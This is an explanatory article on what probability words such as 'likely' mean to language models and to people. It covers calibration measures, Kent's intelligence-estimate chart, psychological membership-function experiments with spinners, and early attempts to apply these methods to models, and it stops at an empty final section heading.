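# What language models mean by "likely" and "possible": measuring probability words

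## What does it mean to ask what a model means by "likely"?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often mark an answer as uncertain. They can do this with a number, but they frequently use probability words instead. These are words or phrases, such as "likely", "possible" or "almost certain", that express how likely something is without giving a number. Psychologists call them verbal probability expressions, and intelligence analysts call them words of estimative probability. They are a type of hedge, which is any wording that weakens a claim, such as "I think".

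A probability word leaves the reader to supply the probability. Suppose a user asks a model when a small railway bridge opened, and the model answers: "The bridge likely opened in 1932." How probable is 1932? At least four numbers have some claim to be what "likely" means here (the figures are invented):

- Ask the model what probability "likely" stands for, and it might reply 80%. This is a word-to-number task, which psychologists gave to people long before anyone gave it to a model. It answers the question of what numbers models attach to the words, and whether people attach the same ones.
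- Watch when the model picks the word. It might write "likely" whenever its confidence lies anywhere between 55% and 95%, in which case the meaning is a range. A researcher can find that range by naming a probability and asking for a word (a number-to-word task), or by estimating how confident the model was each time it wrote "likely" in an ordinary answer. Either way, the result shows whether the model uses the word consistently.
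- Collect the answers in which the model wrote "likely" and check them against the facts. If 60 out of 100 are right, the accuracy by word is 60%. This tells the user how far to rely on 1932.
- Ask the user what they took from the sentence. They might say 65%, and the next user might say 75%. Set beside the model's own number, each reply shows how the model's words differ from those of one particular person.

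Real measurements can differ by more than this. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 expressions from older psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings behind each value. People put "likely" at 0.655. The researchers then fitted a second table to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choosing for each expression the score that best predicted which of the model's answers to science exam questions were right. In that table "likely" scored 0.000. That score probably rests on very few answers, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is always wrong when it says "likely". The fit used 300 training questions per dataset, and Duan and colleagues warn that values for rarely used expressions are unstable. Even with reliable values, the two tables might not match, because they measure different things.

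### Why the four numbers come apart

Describing a word and using it are separate tasks for a model, and its use of a word may not match its description. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked in a fresh query what number that word stood for. The best model's answers were within 5 points of the starting number on average. Four models did worse than if they had answered "50" every time.

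A model can use "likely" in a way that matches its confidence and still be inaccurate, because its confidence can be misplaced. The reader sees only the word, not the model's confidence or its record. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), the computer scientist Mayank Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes something closer to 65%. Kejriwal suggests that people rely on context and personal experience to interpret the word, whereas models may average over conflicting uses in their training text. Gaps in interpretation also occur between people. In the experiments that Budescu and Wallsten (1995) review in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, people who received a probability word generally placed it closer to 50% than the person who had chosen it did.

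Which number matters depends on how it will be used. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, imagine a model that writes "perhaps" whenever its confidence is high. This would mislead almost any reader, but someone who knew the habit could still infer the model's confidence from the word if the model used it consistently. Petridis and colleagues make the opposite point, that a model whose internal probabilities were exactly right could still leave readers with a wrong estimate through its choice of words alone. For a person reading a single answer, the most harmful gap is between the number they take from the word and how often the model is right when it uses that word. The model's own definition and its pattern of use matter mainly because they help explain that gap.

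### How a model produces an answer

A language model produces the word "likely" as it produces the rest of its answer, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The bridge likely opened in", it might give 1932 a probability of 0.6 and 1934 a probability of 0.4 (treating each year as one token, for simplicity). The software then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

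The software usually picks a token by sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce 1932 today and 1934 tomorrow. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same. At 0.5 they become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at 2 about 0.55 and 0.45. Close to zero, the software picks the most probable token almost every time.

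The model generates the hedge by the same process as the date. If asked again, it might write "probably" or leave the hedge out, so a single answer is poor evidence of how it uses a word. Petridis and colleagues therefore asked each model each of their word-to-number questions ten times. They left the temperature at each provider's default because that is what people get in an ordinary chat window. They acknowledge that defaults differ between providers, so some of the variation between models may come from the setting.

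Token probabilities are predictions about text, not estimates of whether an answer is right, and they don't closely match how people complete sentences. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares them with how often people complete a sentence with a given word. Words that three people in four had supplied received model probabilities of only around 0.25. One fact can also be worded in many ways. "In 1932", "during 1932" and "that same year" may all be the same answer, and they split the probability between them, so a low probability can reflect only the choice of phrasing, with no doubt about the date. The probability of the token "likely" measures only how well that word continues the sentence, not how probable it is that the bridge opened in 1932.

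### Internal confidence

Researchers still need to estimate how sure a model is of an answer without relying on its hedges. They usually call this internal or intrinsic confidence. Some methods compute it from token probabilities. Others repeat the question and measure how much the answers agree. This avoids the problem of answers that differ only in wording, as long as a person or another model judges whether two answers have the same content.

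Liu and Cohan take the second route. They record the model's answer, then sample 20 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. A separate model compares each of the 20 with the original sentence and scores it 0 if the two are consistent, 1 if they conflict, and 0.5 if the comparison does not apply. Internal confidence is 1 minus the average score. If 14 of the 20 answers also date the bridge to 1932, 4 give another year and 2 never mention a date, the scores add up to 5 and average 0.25, so the internal confidence is 0.75. Averaging the internal confidence over all the sentences in which a model wrote "likely" measures how the model uses the word in real answers.

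Agreement among repeated answers is only a proxy for confidence. It depends on the temperature, since a lower setting makes the answers more alike regardless of what the model has learned. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned the wrong opening date may repeat it 20 times out of 20.

### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they announced a 70% chance of rain. For language models, the common yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). One groups the answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

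ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

Take a model that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points | 0 |

The ECE is 11 percentage points, or 0.11. A perfect score is zero, but a model can achieve it even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero.

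If a model expresses its confidence in words, the researcher has to turn each word into a number before computing a gap. Suppose the model had written "likely" on the 30 answers in the middle row. If "likely" counts as 80%, the number the model gives for the word, the gap in that row is 30 points and the overall ECE rises to 0.14. If it counts as 65%, the number the reader takes it to mean, the ECE is 0.095. The model's measured calibration therefore depends on whose meaning the researcher adopts, even though the answers and the facts are the same.

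In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) define a word's value as the share of answers the model got right when using it on one set of questions. This avoids choosing between the model's definition and the reader's. They then test that value on other questions, because on the original set it would match the model's accuracy by construction. Liu and Cohan instead study whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence, which the literature calls faithful calibration. A model can pass this test and still fail the ordinary calibration test. For example, if it has 90% confidence in a false claim and writes "very likely", it reports its confidence faithfully but misinforms the reader.

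### Kent's attempt to fix the words

People wanted to tie words like "likely" to known numbers long before language models existed. In a March 1951 estimate, the American intelligence agencies judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked a few days after publication what odds the phrase stood for. Kent's own figure was about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but the planners had assumed something considerably lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their odds ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

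Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to draw up a chart. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, then gave this up because the evidence behind an intelligence estimate could not support such fine distinctions. The second version started from the numbers and had five grades between impossibility and certainty:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
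| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

"Likely" counted as a synonym of "probable". Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed at it, and a group Kent nicknamed the "poets" opposed it. They thought the rule would impoverish the prose and doubted that readers would notice the precision. Also, no one could stop a director of the agency from adding their own phrase at the last meeting. Kent dropped the idea of an agreed vocabulary, and according to a headnote in a later publication of the essay, the effort to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". In a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions, which gave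 each side some support.

People went on using words partly because speakers and listeners want different things. In a survey of 442 students that Budescu and Wallsten describe, 65% preferred to give their own judgments in words, and 70% preferred to receive other people's in numbers. About a third held both preferences. Those who favoured words found them easier, more natural and more personal. A better reason is that most opinions about chances are vague, and a word can show this where "72%" would hide it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that speakers can rarely compute a precise probability.

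Official definitions of probability words have worked in at least one narrow setting. Under rules from 1984, forecasters at the US National Weather Service could use "likely" only for a 60% or 70% chance of rain, and "chance" only for 30% to 50%. When researchers asked such forecasters to interpret "chance" in medical statements, the official meaning did not carry over. On average, they took it to mean 39% when it described a twisted ankle turning out to be a sprain, and 18% when it described life-threatening effects from a flu shot. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated". By then, they and their colleagues had started measuring meanings instead, using curves called membership functions that show how well a word fits each probability from 0 to 1.

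## How do psychologists measure the vague meaning of a probability word?

A membership function treats a probability word as a concept whose members are probabilities. Membership can be partial, as it is with the word "tall". A man of 195 cm is tall, a man of 150 cm isn't, and a man of 180 cm is tall to some degree. In *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, Hersh and Caramazza (1976) took up the proposal that every word has a border region like this, where it gradually stops applying. They drew on fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which a thing can partly belong to a set.

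The membership function of a word w gives each probability p from 0 to 1 a number, written μ_w(p). The number is 0 if w doesn't describe p at all and 1 if p is a perfect example of w. Anything in between means that w describes p to some degree. Each curve stands for one person's understanding of the word in one context. Here is an invented curve for "likely", with points 0.1 apart:

| Probability | 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
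|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in "likely" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This person would give 70% as the single best number, but a researcher wouldn't learn from that answer that 80% fits almost as well and 60% only half as well. If asked for a range, the person would say "50% to 100%", which doesn't show that 70% fits better than 50%.

The range also depends on how strict the person is. Someone who counts only probabilities with a membership of at least 0.5 would answer "60% to 80%" from the same curve. Budescu and Wallsten suspect that people set such a threshold and change it with the instructions or the stakes, though they knew of no test of this. A person who sets the threshold at 1 usually has only one number to report, which would explain why few subjects in two experiments gave a range when offered the option.

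The curve is not a probability distribution. The heights of a distribution must add up to 1, so more weight on 0.8 means less weight elsewhere. The heights in the table add up to 3.0, and a word can fit every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 perfectly. The curve also doesn't show how often a person uses the word. "Likely" fits 0.9 to degree 0.4 here, but the person may never use it for 0.9 because "very likely" fits better.

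### Peak, centre and width

For many purposes a researcher has to boil the curve down to a number or two. The simplest choice is the peak, the probability with the highest membership, which is 0.7 in the example. If several probabilities tie, one takes their mean. Another choice is the centre of gravity, an average of all the probabilities in which each counts in proportion to its membership:

centre = sum of p × μ(p) ÷ sum of μ(p)

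For the invented curve, the numerator is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.72 + 0.36 + 0.10 = 2.23. Dividing by 3.0 gives a centre of about 0.74, which is above the peak because the curve falls more slowly on the right than on the left.

Width can also be measured in several ways. The support, which is the set of all probabilities with a membership above zero, runs from 0.5 to 1.0. A measure like a standard deviation, weighted by membership, gives 0.11. Budescu and Wallsten leave it to experiments to determine which measure of location, if any, is best.

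They also assume that people keep the whole vague meaning in mind until a task forces them to narrow it, perhaps to a single value. They write that "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions". For example, a traveller who hears that rain is "likely" can leave the meaning vague until she has to decide whether to pack an umbrella.

### Judging pairs of spinners

The invented curve would be worth little if real people couldn't produce one reliably. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) asked whether they can, and ran two experiments to find out. The first covered ten phrases:

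- "almost impossible", "doubtful", "improbable" and "unlikely";
- "tossup" and "possible";
- "good chance", "likely", "probable" and "almost certain".

The subjects saw each probability as a spinner, a disc with a coloured sector and an imaginary pointer that could stop anywhere, so a larger sector meant a higher chance of the pointer landing on it. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, explain that people estimate such chances very accurately and that the display makes the task concrete. Spinners also avoid numerals, which have vague meanings of their own. In another experiment, subjects gave numerical probabilities a highest and a lowest rating on an unmarked scale. The gap between the two ratings was smaller than for words, but it did not vanish.

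In the main task, the subject saw a phrase with two spinners and judged which spinner the phrase described better, and by how much. In a separate task, the subject saw one spinner with two phrases and judged which phrase described it better, and by how much. The researchers built the curves from the spinner comparisons alone and kept the phrase comparisons as a check.

For the follow-up paper *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) paid 20 graduate students $25 each for three sessions of about 45 minutes. Each student judged five phrases from a pool of 13. A phrase appeared at the top of the screen with two spinners showing different probabilities, and the student used a joystick to move an arrow along a line between them. Moving the arrow all the way to one spinner meant that the phrase described it much better than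 the other, while a position just off centre meant that the phrase described the nearer spinner slightly better. Each phrase was tested with six probabilities, which make 15 pairs, so a student made 75 of these judgments per session.

### From arrow positions to a curve

Suppose a student judging "likely" moves the arrow further towards the 70% spinner when the other spinner shows 50% than when it shows 90%. "Likely" then favours 70% over 50% more strongly than it favours 70% over 90%. All the pairs can be put in order in this way. The researchers then want a height for each probability such that the differences in height come out in the same order as the judgments:

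μ(a) − μ(b) ≥ μ(c) − μ(d) exactly when the preference for a over b is at least as strong as the preference for c over d

For some sets of judgments, no such heights exist. Measurement theorists have worked out conditions that guarantee they do, called the axioms of an algebraic-difference structure. One condition is that the order must contain no cycles. Another is that adjacent preferences must combine consistently. Suppose the preference for 70% over 60% is at least as strong as that for 80% over 90%, and the preference for 60% over 50% is at least as strong as that for 90% over 100%. Then the preference for 70% over 50% must be at least as strong as that for 80% over 100%. If a subject's answers keep breaking this rule, no curve can reproduce them.

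The main advantage of this method over asking people to draw a curve is that it can show that a membership function is the wrong model for someone, if their judgments violate the axioms. Wallsten and colleagues found that their subjects' judgments satisfied the axioms well.

Passing the test shows that suitable heights exist, and the researcher still has to compute them. Difference scaling starts from the arrow position R, which is 1 at the left end of the line, 0.5 in the middle and 0 at the right end. It turns R into a score D = 2R − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Take invented judgments of "likely" for three spinners. With 70% on the left, the arrow stops at 0.9 against 50% and at 0.7 against 90%. With 90% on the left, it stops at 0.7 against 50%. The scores are:

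| Spinner | Against 50% | Against 70% | Against 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The averages match the heights except for their units. If the researcher shifts and stretches the averages so that they run from 0 to 1, "likely" gets a membership of 0 at 50%, 1 at 70% and 0.5 at 90%.

Ratio scaling instead treats the student's judgments as how many times better one spinner fits than the other. It converts R to R ÷ (1 − R), so the arrow at 0.9 means "nine times better". It then averages the ratios by multiplying them and taking a root. The same judgments now give 0.13, 1 and 0.36.

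To compare ratio scaling with difference scaling, researchers use the heights from each to predict the arrow positions, then correlate the predictions with the real positions. In the 1986 experiments, both methods fitted well and neither was clearly better. Rapoport and colleagues attributed this to spinners whose probabilities were too close together to distinguish the two. When they spaced theirs 0.09 apart, difference scaling fitted better. Its heights were also more stable, with an average correlation of 0.86 between two sessions, compared with 0.75 for ratio scaling.

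### What the curves look like

Before making the comparisons, the subjects in the 1986 study gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could stand for. The median range was about 0.1 wide for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and more than 0.5 wide for "possible". Each range came from one person, so its width shows how vague the phrase was to that person rather than how much people disagreed.

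The curves confirmed this. They also differed greatly between people, while one person's curve for a phrase stayed roughly the same from one session to the next. Most had a single peak or rose or fell steadily. Rapoport and colleagues found the same pattern and counted the shapes. They measured each of the 100 combinations of student and phrase by two methods, which gave 200 curves:

| Phrase | Rising | Falling | Single peak | Other |
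|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 6 | 3 | 22 | 9 |
| "probable", "likely" | 17 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| "improbable", "unlikely" | 0 | 16 | 21 | 3 |
| "rather probable", "rather likely" | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| "rather improbable", "rather unlikely" | 0 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| "very probable", "very likely" | 17 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "very improbable", "very unlikely" | 0 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

If we ignore small dips, nine in ten curves have a shape that makes sense for the phrase. Almost half of the curves that don't are for "possible".

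In the row for "probable" and "likely", 17 of the 40 curves rise all the way to 95%, the highest probability offered. In another 20, the word's fit peaks at a lower probability and then declines. People with rising curves can hear "likely" as compatible with near certainty, while people with single-peaked curves tend to hear it as a sign that the speaker is less sure than that. Budescu and Wallsten point out that some of the rising curves might have turned down if the spinners had gone closer to 100%. But the split also appears in a later experiment of theirs, in which 44% of the curves for "very good chance" rose steadily and 44% had a single peak.

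Researchers can also use the curves to test how a modifier changes a word's meaning. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, had suggested that "very" squares each membership, so a perfect fit of 1 would stay at 1, while 0.9 would drop to 0.81 and 0.5 to 0.25. Others had proposed that "very" shifts the whole curve along the scale. Rapoport and colleagues looked at ten students whose curves for the plain word rose or fell steadily. Seven matched a looser version of Zadeh's idea, in which "very" could raise memberships to any power, and none matched the shift. Raising memberships to a power can't explain the results for students whose curves had a single peak, because it leaves the peak where it was. In most of their curves, "very" removed the peak, so the phrase fitted best at the end of the range. "Rather" had no consistent effect, perhaps because it strengthens the word for some people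 and weakens it for others.

### Cheaper ways to get a curve

Comparing every pair of n probabilities takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, or 55 per word for eleven probabilities. Direct rating takes only eleven, because the subject sees one probability at a time and marks on a line how well the word describes it.

Norwich and Turksen had earlier tried direct rating on the word "tall", using a life-sized wooden man of adjustable height. Subjects set a pointer to show how tall the figure was. In a reverse version, the experimenter set the pointer and the subject adjusted the figure to match. Both versions appeared to give the same curve, but Norwich and Turksen published no detailed comparison.

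Rapoport and colleagues made a stricter comparison by having the same students do both direct rating and pair comparison. The two methods gave equally stable results and, in almost all cases, curves of the same shape. But in 52 of the 100 cases the directly rated curve was higher at nearly every point, and the opposite was rare. Direct rating therefore makes a word look vaguer than pair comparison does.

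The researchers also had the students rank the six spinners from best to worst for each phrase, to check which method was more accurate. Ranking doesn't require students to judge how much better one spinner fits than another. The pair comparisons agreed slightly better with these rankings than the direct ratings did (average correlation 0.88 versus 0.82), and this was true for 15 of the 20 students. Rapoport and colleagues still thought direct rating was good enough for many purposes.

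Direct rating has since become the usual choice. In one common version, participants see a word on a screen with eleven sliders, for 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and rate how well each number could replace the word. The method can also be used in other languages. In *Semantics and Pragmatics of Vague Probability Expressions*, Kipper and Jameson (1994) measured German speakers' curves for 12 adverb phrases and 17 forms of modal verbs (the counterparts of "may" and "must"). The 29 expressions fell largely into three fairly uniform classes, so a long list of phrases can have fewer distinct meanings.

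A two-step method needs only three numbers from each person per word. Each person first gives the most typical probability for the word and the lowest and highest probabilities it could mean. Software then fits one smooth curve to the whole group's answers. The curve peaks at the average typical value, the average lowest and highest values set how far it extends on each side, and the spread of the answers determines how steeply it falls. The two sides can differ in shape because many words have lopsided meanings.

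Part of the width of a group curve reflects disagreement between people, and part reflects vagueness within each person, but the curve doesn't show how much comes from each. Suppose "likely" means about 60% to half of a group and about 90% to the other half. The group curve would peak at 75%, a value neither half had in mind. So a group curve can't replace an individual reader's curve. Rapoport and colleagues call averages over different people's curves meaningless. That seems too strong for describing a population, since a public agency has to choose one wording for everybody.

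A similar caution applies to *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, in which Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) studied 18 expressions with 115 subjects. They used three methods:

- People gave the single number that best represented each expression.
- People gave the range of numbers from 0% to 100% that an expression could represent.
- People saw the multiples of 5% from 5% to 95% and said which expressions were appropriate for each.

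The methods gave similar results, with average correlations above 0.85 between any two of them. Expressions with "probable" had the same numerical meaning as those with "likely". Positive expressions, except those with "chance", were generally closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, so "likely" is weaker than "unlikely".

Reagan and colleagues plotted curves that look like membership functions but show the share of people who accepted each number. If half the subjects accept 60% for "likely", each subject may still have a sharp idea of the word but disagree with others about which numbers it covers. Budescu and Wallsten add that the spread could also come from errors in people's answers. The high correlations show that the group's answers hardly depend on the question format, but they don't show how vague the word is to any one person.

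Researchers have used these measurements to improve official vocabularies like the one Kent gave up on. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built word lists from how people interpreted the terms. Readers understood these lists better than those then in use at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence. Methods that captured the full meaning of a term worked especially well.

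### Do the curves measure meaning?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes several ways to interpret a graded membership curve for a vague word. In one, the height of the curve is the probability that a person will judge the word to apply, so a membership of 0.5 for "likely" at 60% means that they would call a 60% chance "likely" about half the time. In fuzzy logic, the height is a degree of truth, so "60% is likely" is half true. Some psychologists treat the height as similarity to a typical case. The same judgments could fit any of these interpretations.

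Budescu and Wallsten leave this question open and treat a curve as meaningful if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to construct it. In a first test, the curves satisfactorily predicted how participants in the 1986 study compared phrases. Budescu and Wallsten admit that this was a weak test, because comparing phrases is so similar to the task used to construct the curves.

In one of the later, harder tests, subjects saw two expressions, each a word or a number, and had to pick the larger or the smaller as fast as they could. The closer the two expressions were, the longer subjects took. A model of their reaction times did 70% better with membership functions than without them.

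In another experiment, people bid for lotteries after reading forecasters' descriptions of the odds. The researchers had also measured how each bidder understood the forecasters' phrases. In 23% of cases, the phrase fitted the forecaster's own probability perfectly, according to the bidder's curve. In another 27%, the fit wasn't perfect, but no other phrase the forecaster had used would have fitted better. Budescu and Wallsten call the result remarkable given how many phrases the forecasters used. In the remaining cases, about half, the bidder would have found another of the forecaster's phrases at least as good.

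Rapoport and colleagues follow Norwich and Turksen in rejecting the demand that a vague word have an exact curve. If "likely" has no sharp edge, it seems wrong to say that it fits 60% to a degree of exactly 0.5, and describing the vagueness of that number with a second curve would require a third, and so on without end. A person asked the same question several times will put the arrow in slightly different places, and the average of those answers can serve as the membership. Hearing tests similarly use repeated trials to find a usable threshold, even though no exact loudness separates the tones a person hears from those they miss.

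A more practical difficulty is that pair comparisons fix only the differences between heights, so the researcher has to choose where zero lies. If we take the invented curve for "likely" from 0 to 1.0, add 0.25 to every height, and rescale so that the peak is 1 again, all the differences keep their order, and the new curve fits the comparisons as well as the old one did. The peak stays at a probability of 0.7, but the centre of gravity falls from 0.74 to 0.63 because the low probabilities now carry some weight. The peak is therefore safer than the centre for comparing one person's "likely" with another's. Rapoport and colleagues say that they had no evidence of a true zero. They also had to assume a common scale to compare heights between methods and phrases, and they defend this untestable assumption because it gave sensible results.

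The gap between direct rating and pair comparison also suggests that the task may shape the answer. Rapoport and colleagues offer two explanations. A word's meaning might change with the way people are asked about it, or it might stay the same while some tasks distort it more than others, for instance because a rating forces people to consult an inner number scale. They find the second explanation more sensible but concede that they can't decide between the two from their data. The similar shapes of the curves support the second explanation, since a meaning that changed with every question would probably not produce the same kind of curve twice.

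Context also affects what a probability word means, as the weather forecasters' shifting readings of "chance" show. Wallsten and colleagues accordingly claimed to have measured meanings only for their own subjects in their own experimental setting. The chance on a spinner is exact and in plain view, whereas someone who says that a bridge "likely" opened in 1932 is reporting gaps in their knowledge. Budescu and Wallsten treat the first kind of uncertainty as precise and the second as vague. A curve from spinners may carry over to statements about bridges, but this needs to be tested separately. The lottery experiment didn't test it, because its forecasters were also describing chance events.

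Finally, probability words differ in what they draw attention to. "There is some chance of rain" and "rain is doubtful" could both describe a probability of 20%, but the first leads the listener to think of reasons why it might rain, and the second of reasons why it might not. The psychologists Teigen and Brun argued that most probability phrases have one of these two directions, regardless of the probability they convey. In *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) ran two experiments to test whether a phrase's curve could predict its direction.

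## Can the same method be used on a language model?

Direct rating and pair comparison can in principle be used on a language model, because they need only a subject who can judge how well a word describes a probability, and a language model can answer such questions. But a literature search in late 2026 found no study that measured a full membership function for a probability word in a language model. The search wasn't exhaustive, so one may exist.

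The closest match is a study of words for amounts. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) showed 203 people images containing between 2 and 100 objects. The participants used a slider to rate the accuracy of sentences such as "There are many apples in the image." This is direct rating, with counts in place of probabilities. The average rating for "many" rose gradually with the count, and the rating for "few" fell.

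The researchers then asked five small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to rate the same sentences from 0 to 100. Two mostly failed to give a number. The other three nearly always answered at or near one end of the scale, so the ratings formed a gradual slope only when averaged over many images. The ratings were also unrelated to the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences as descriptions of the amount in the image. All five models are now old, and newer ones may give more graded answers.

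An earlier study, *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021), tested temperature words on a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Given "It is 70 degrees in the living room", the model gave a probability of 0.93 that "It is cool in the living room" follows. The probability was 0.90 for "warm", 0.71 for "hot", and almost zero for "cold" and "freezing". Squaring the curve for "warm" across all temperatures gave roughly the curve for "hot", which resembles Zadeh's rule for "very".

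Misra and Rayz warn that these probabilities can't be translated directly into memberships. A model might assign a 71% probability to 70 degrees counting as hot, which differs from 70 degrees having a membership of 0.71 in "hot". Singh, by contrast, treats a model's likelihoods as equivalent to membership functions. *Fuzzy Reasoning Chain (FRC)* (2025) goes further by prompting a model for the degree to which a text belongs to a class such as "positive". Psychologists test this sort of assumption with the axioms in the pair-comparison method before they rely on it.

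### What published studies measure instead

The first studies tested whether models could tell probability words apart. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, gave models a short description and two versions of a conclusion, such as "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". Annotators had estimated how probable each conclusion was. The right version used the word whose median value in a survey of 123 people came closest to that estimate, and the wrong version used a word at least 40 points away. A model passed an item if it gave the right version the higher score.

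Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-2 scored 46%, two versions of RoBERTa scored 53% and 55%, and two human researchers scored about 90%. In two other tasks that required combining several uncertain facts, the models scored between 42% and 63%, and the humans scored 97% and 93.5%. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised RoBERTa's score on the first task to 84%. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can distinguish words with very different meanings.

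Studies of later models ask for numbers, which researchers summarise in different ways:

- A single number. Petridis and colleagues ask what probability a word stands for and average ten answers.
- A histogram of answers. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, put each word into 60 sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". They asked how probable Maria thinks this is and counted how often each number came up. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, also collected answers across contexts, and for some words every answer was the same.
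- A Beta distribution, which is a smooth curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its height at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b set its location and width. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, fit such curves to surveys of people, and the same could be done with a model's histogram.

None of these is a membership function. To see the difference, take a made-up word, "plorable", and a model for which it fits every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 perfectly. Asked 100 times for the best single number, the model says 60% in 90 cases, 50% in five and 70% in five. A Beta distribution with the same mean and spread has a ≈ 143 and b ≈ 96. All the figures are invented:

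| Probability | Membership in "plorable" | Share of best guesses | Height of the Beta curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.90 | 12.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is as likely to accept 40% or 80% as 60% for "plorable", but it picks 60%, the middle of the range, when it has to name one number. The histogram alone would therefore suggest that the word means almost exactly 60%. Repeating the question ten thousand times wouldn't help, because no single answer shows how wide the range is. A histogram can also make a word look vaguer than it is. If a word means about 50% in one scenario and about 80% in another, the combined histogram will be wide even though the word is precise in each.

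The Beta curve is narrow because the histogram is. Its heights also can't be read as degrees of fit, because they are probability densities. The area under the curve must equal 1, so a narrow curve has to be tall, which is why a height of 12.6 is possible.

Turning the membership curve into a density doesn't solve this. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve for "plorable" is 0.6, so dividing by the area gives a peak of about 1.7. A narrower word with an area of 0.1 would peak at 10. Both words fit their best probabilities perfectly, yet the narrower one would look six times as good.

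A density suits a different question, namely which probabilities a speaker probably had in mind when they wrote "plorable". Wang and colleagues need to know this because they measure calibration. The answer depends partly on how often each probability comes up and which other words the speaker could have used, but neither affects how well "plorable" fits 40%.

Asking a model the same yes-or-no question many times comes closer to measuring a membership function. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams (2024) asked GPT-3.5 whether the legal term "vehicle" includes objects such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard. They ran each prompt 100 times to get the distribution of replies. A researcher could likewise ask whether "likely" describes a 60% chance, repeat the question for other probabilities, and plot the share of yes answers for each. That curve could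 stay near 1 over a wide range of probabilities. It would count as a membership function if membership means the probability that the subject judges the word to apply. But at a temperature of zero the model would normally give the same reply every time, so the curve would jump between 0 and 1.

### Collecting the judgments

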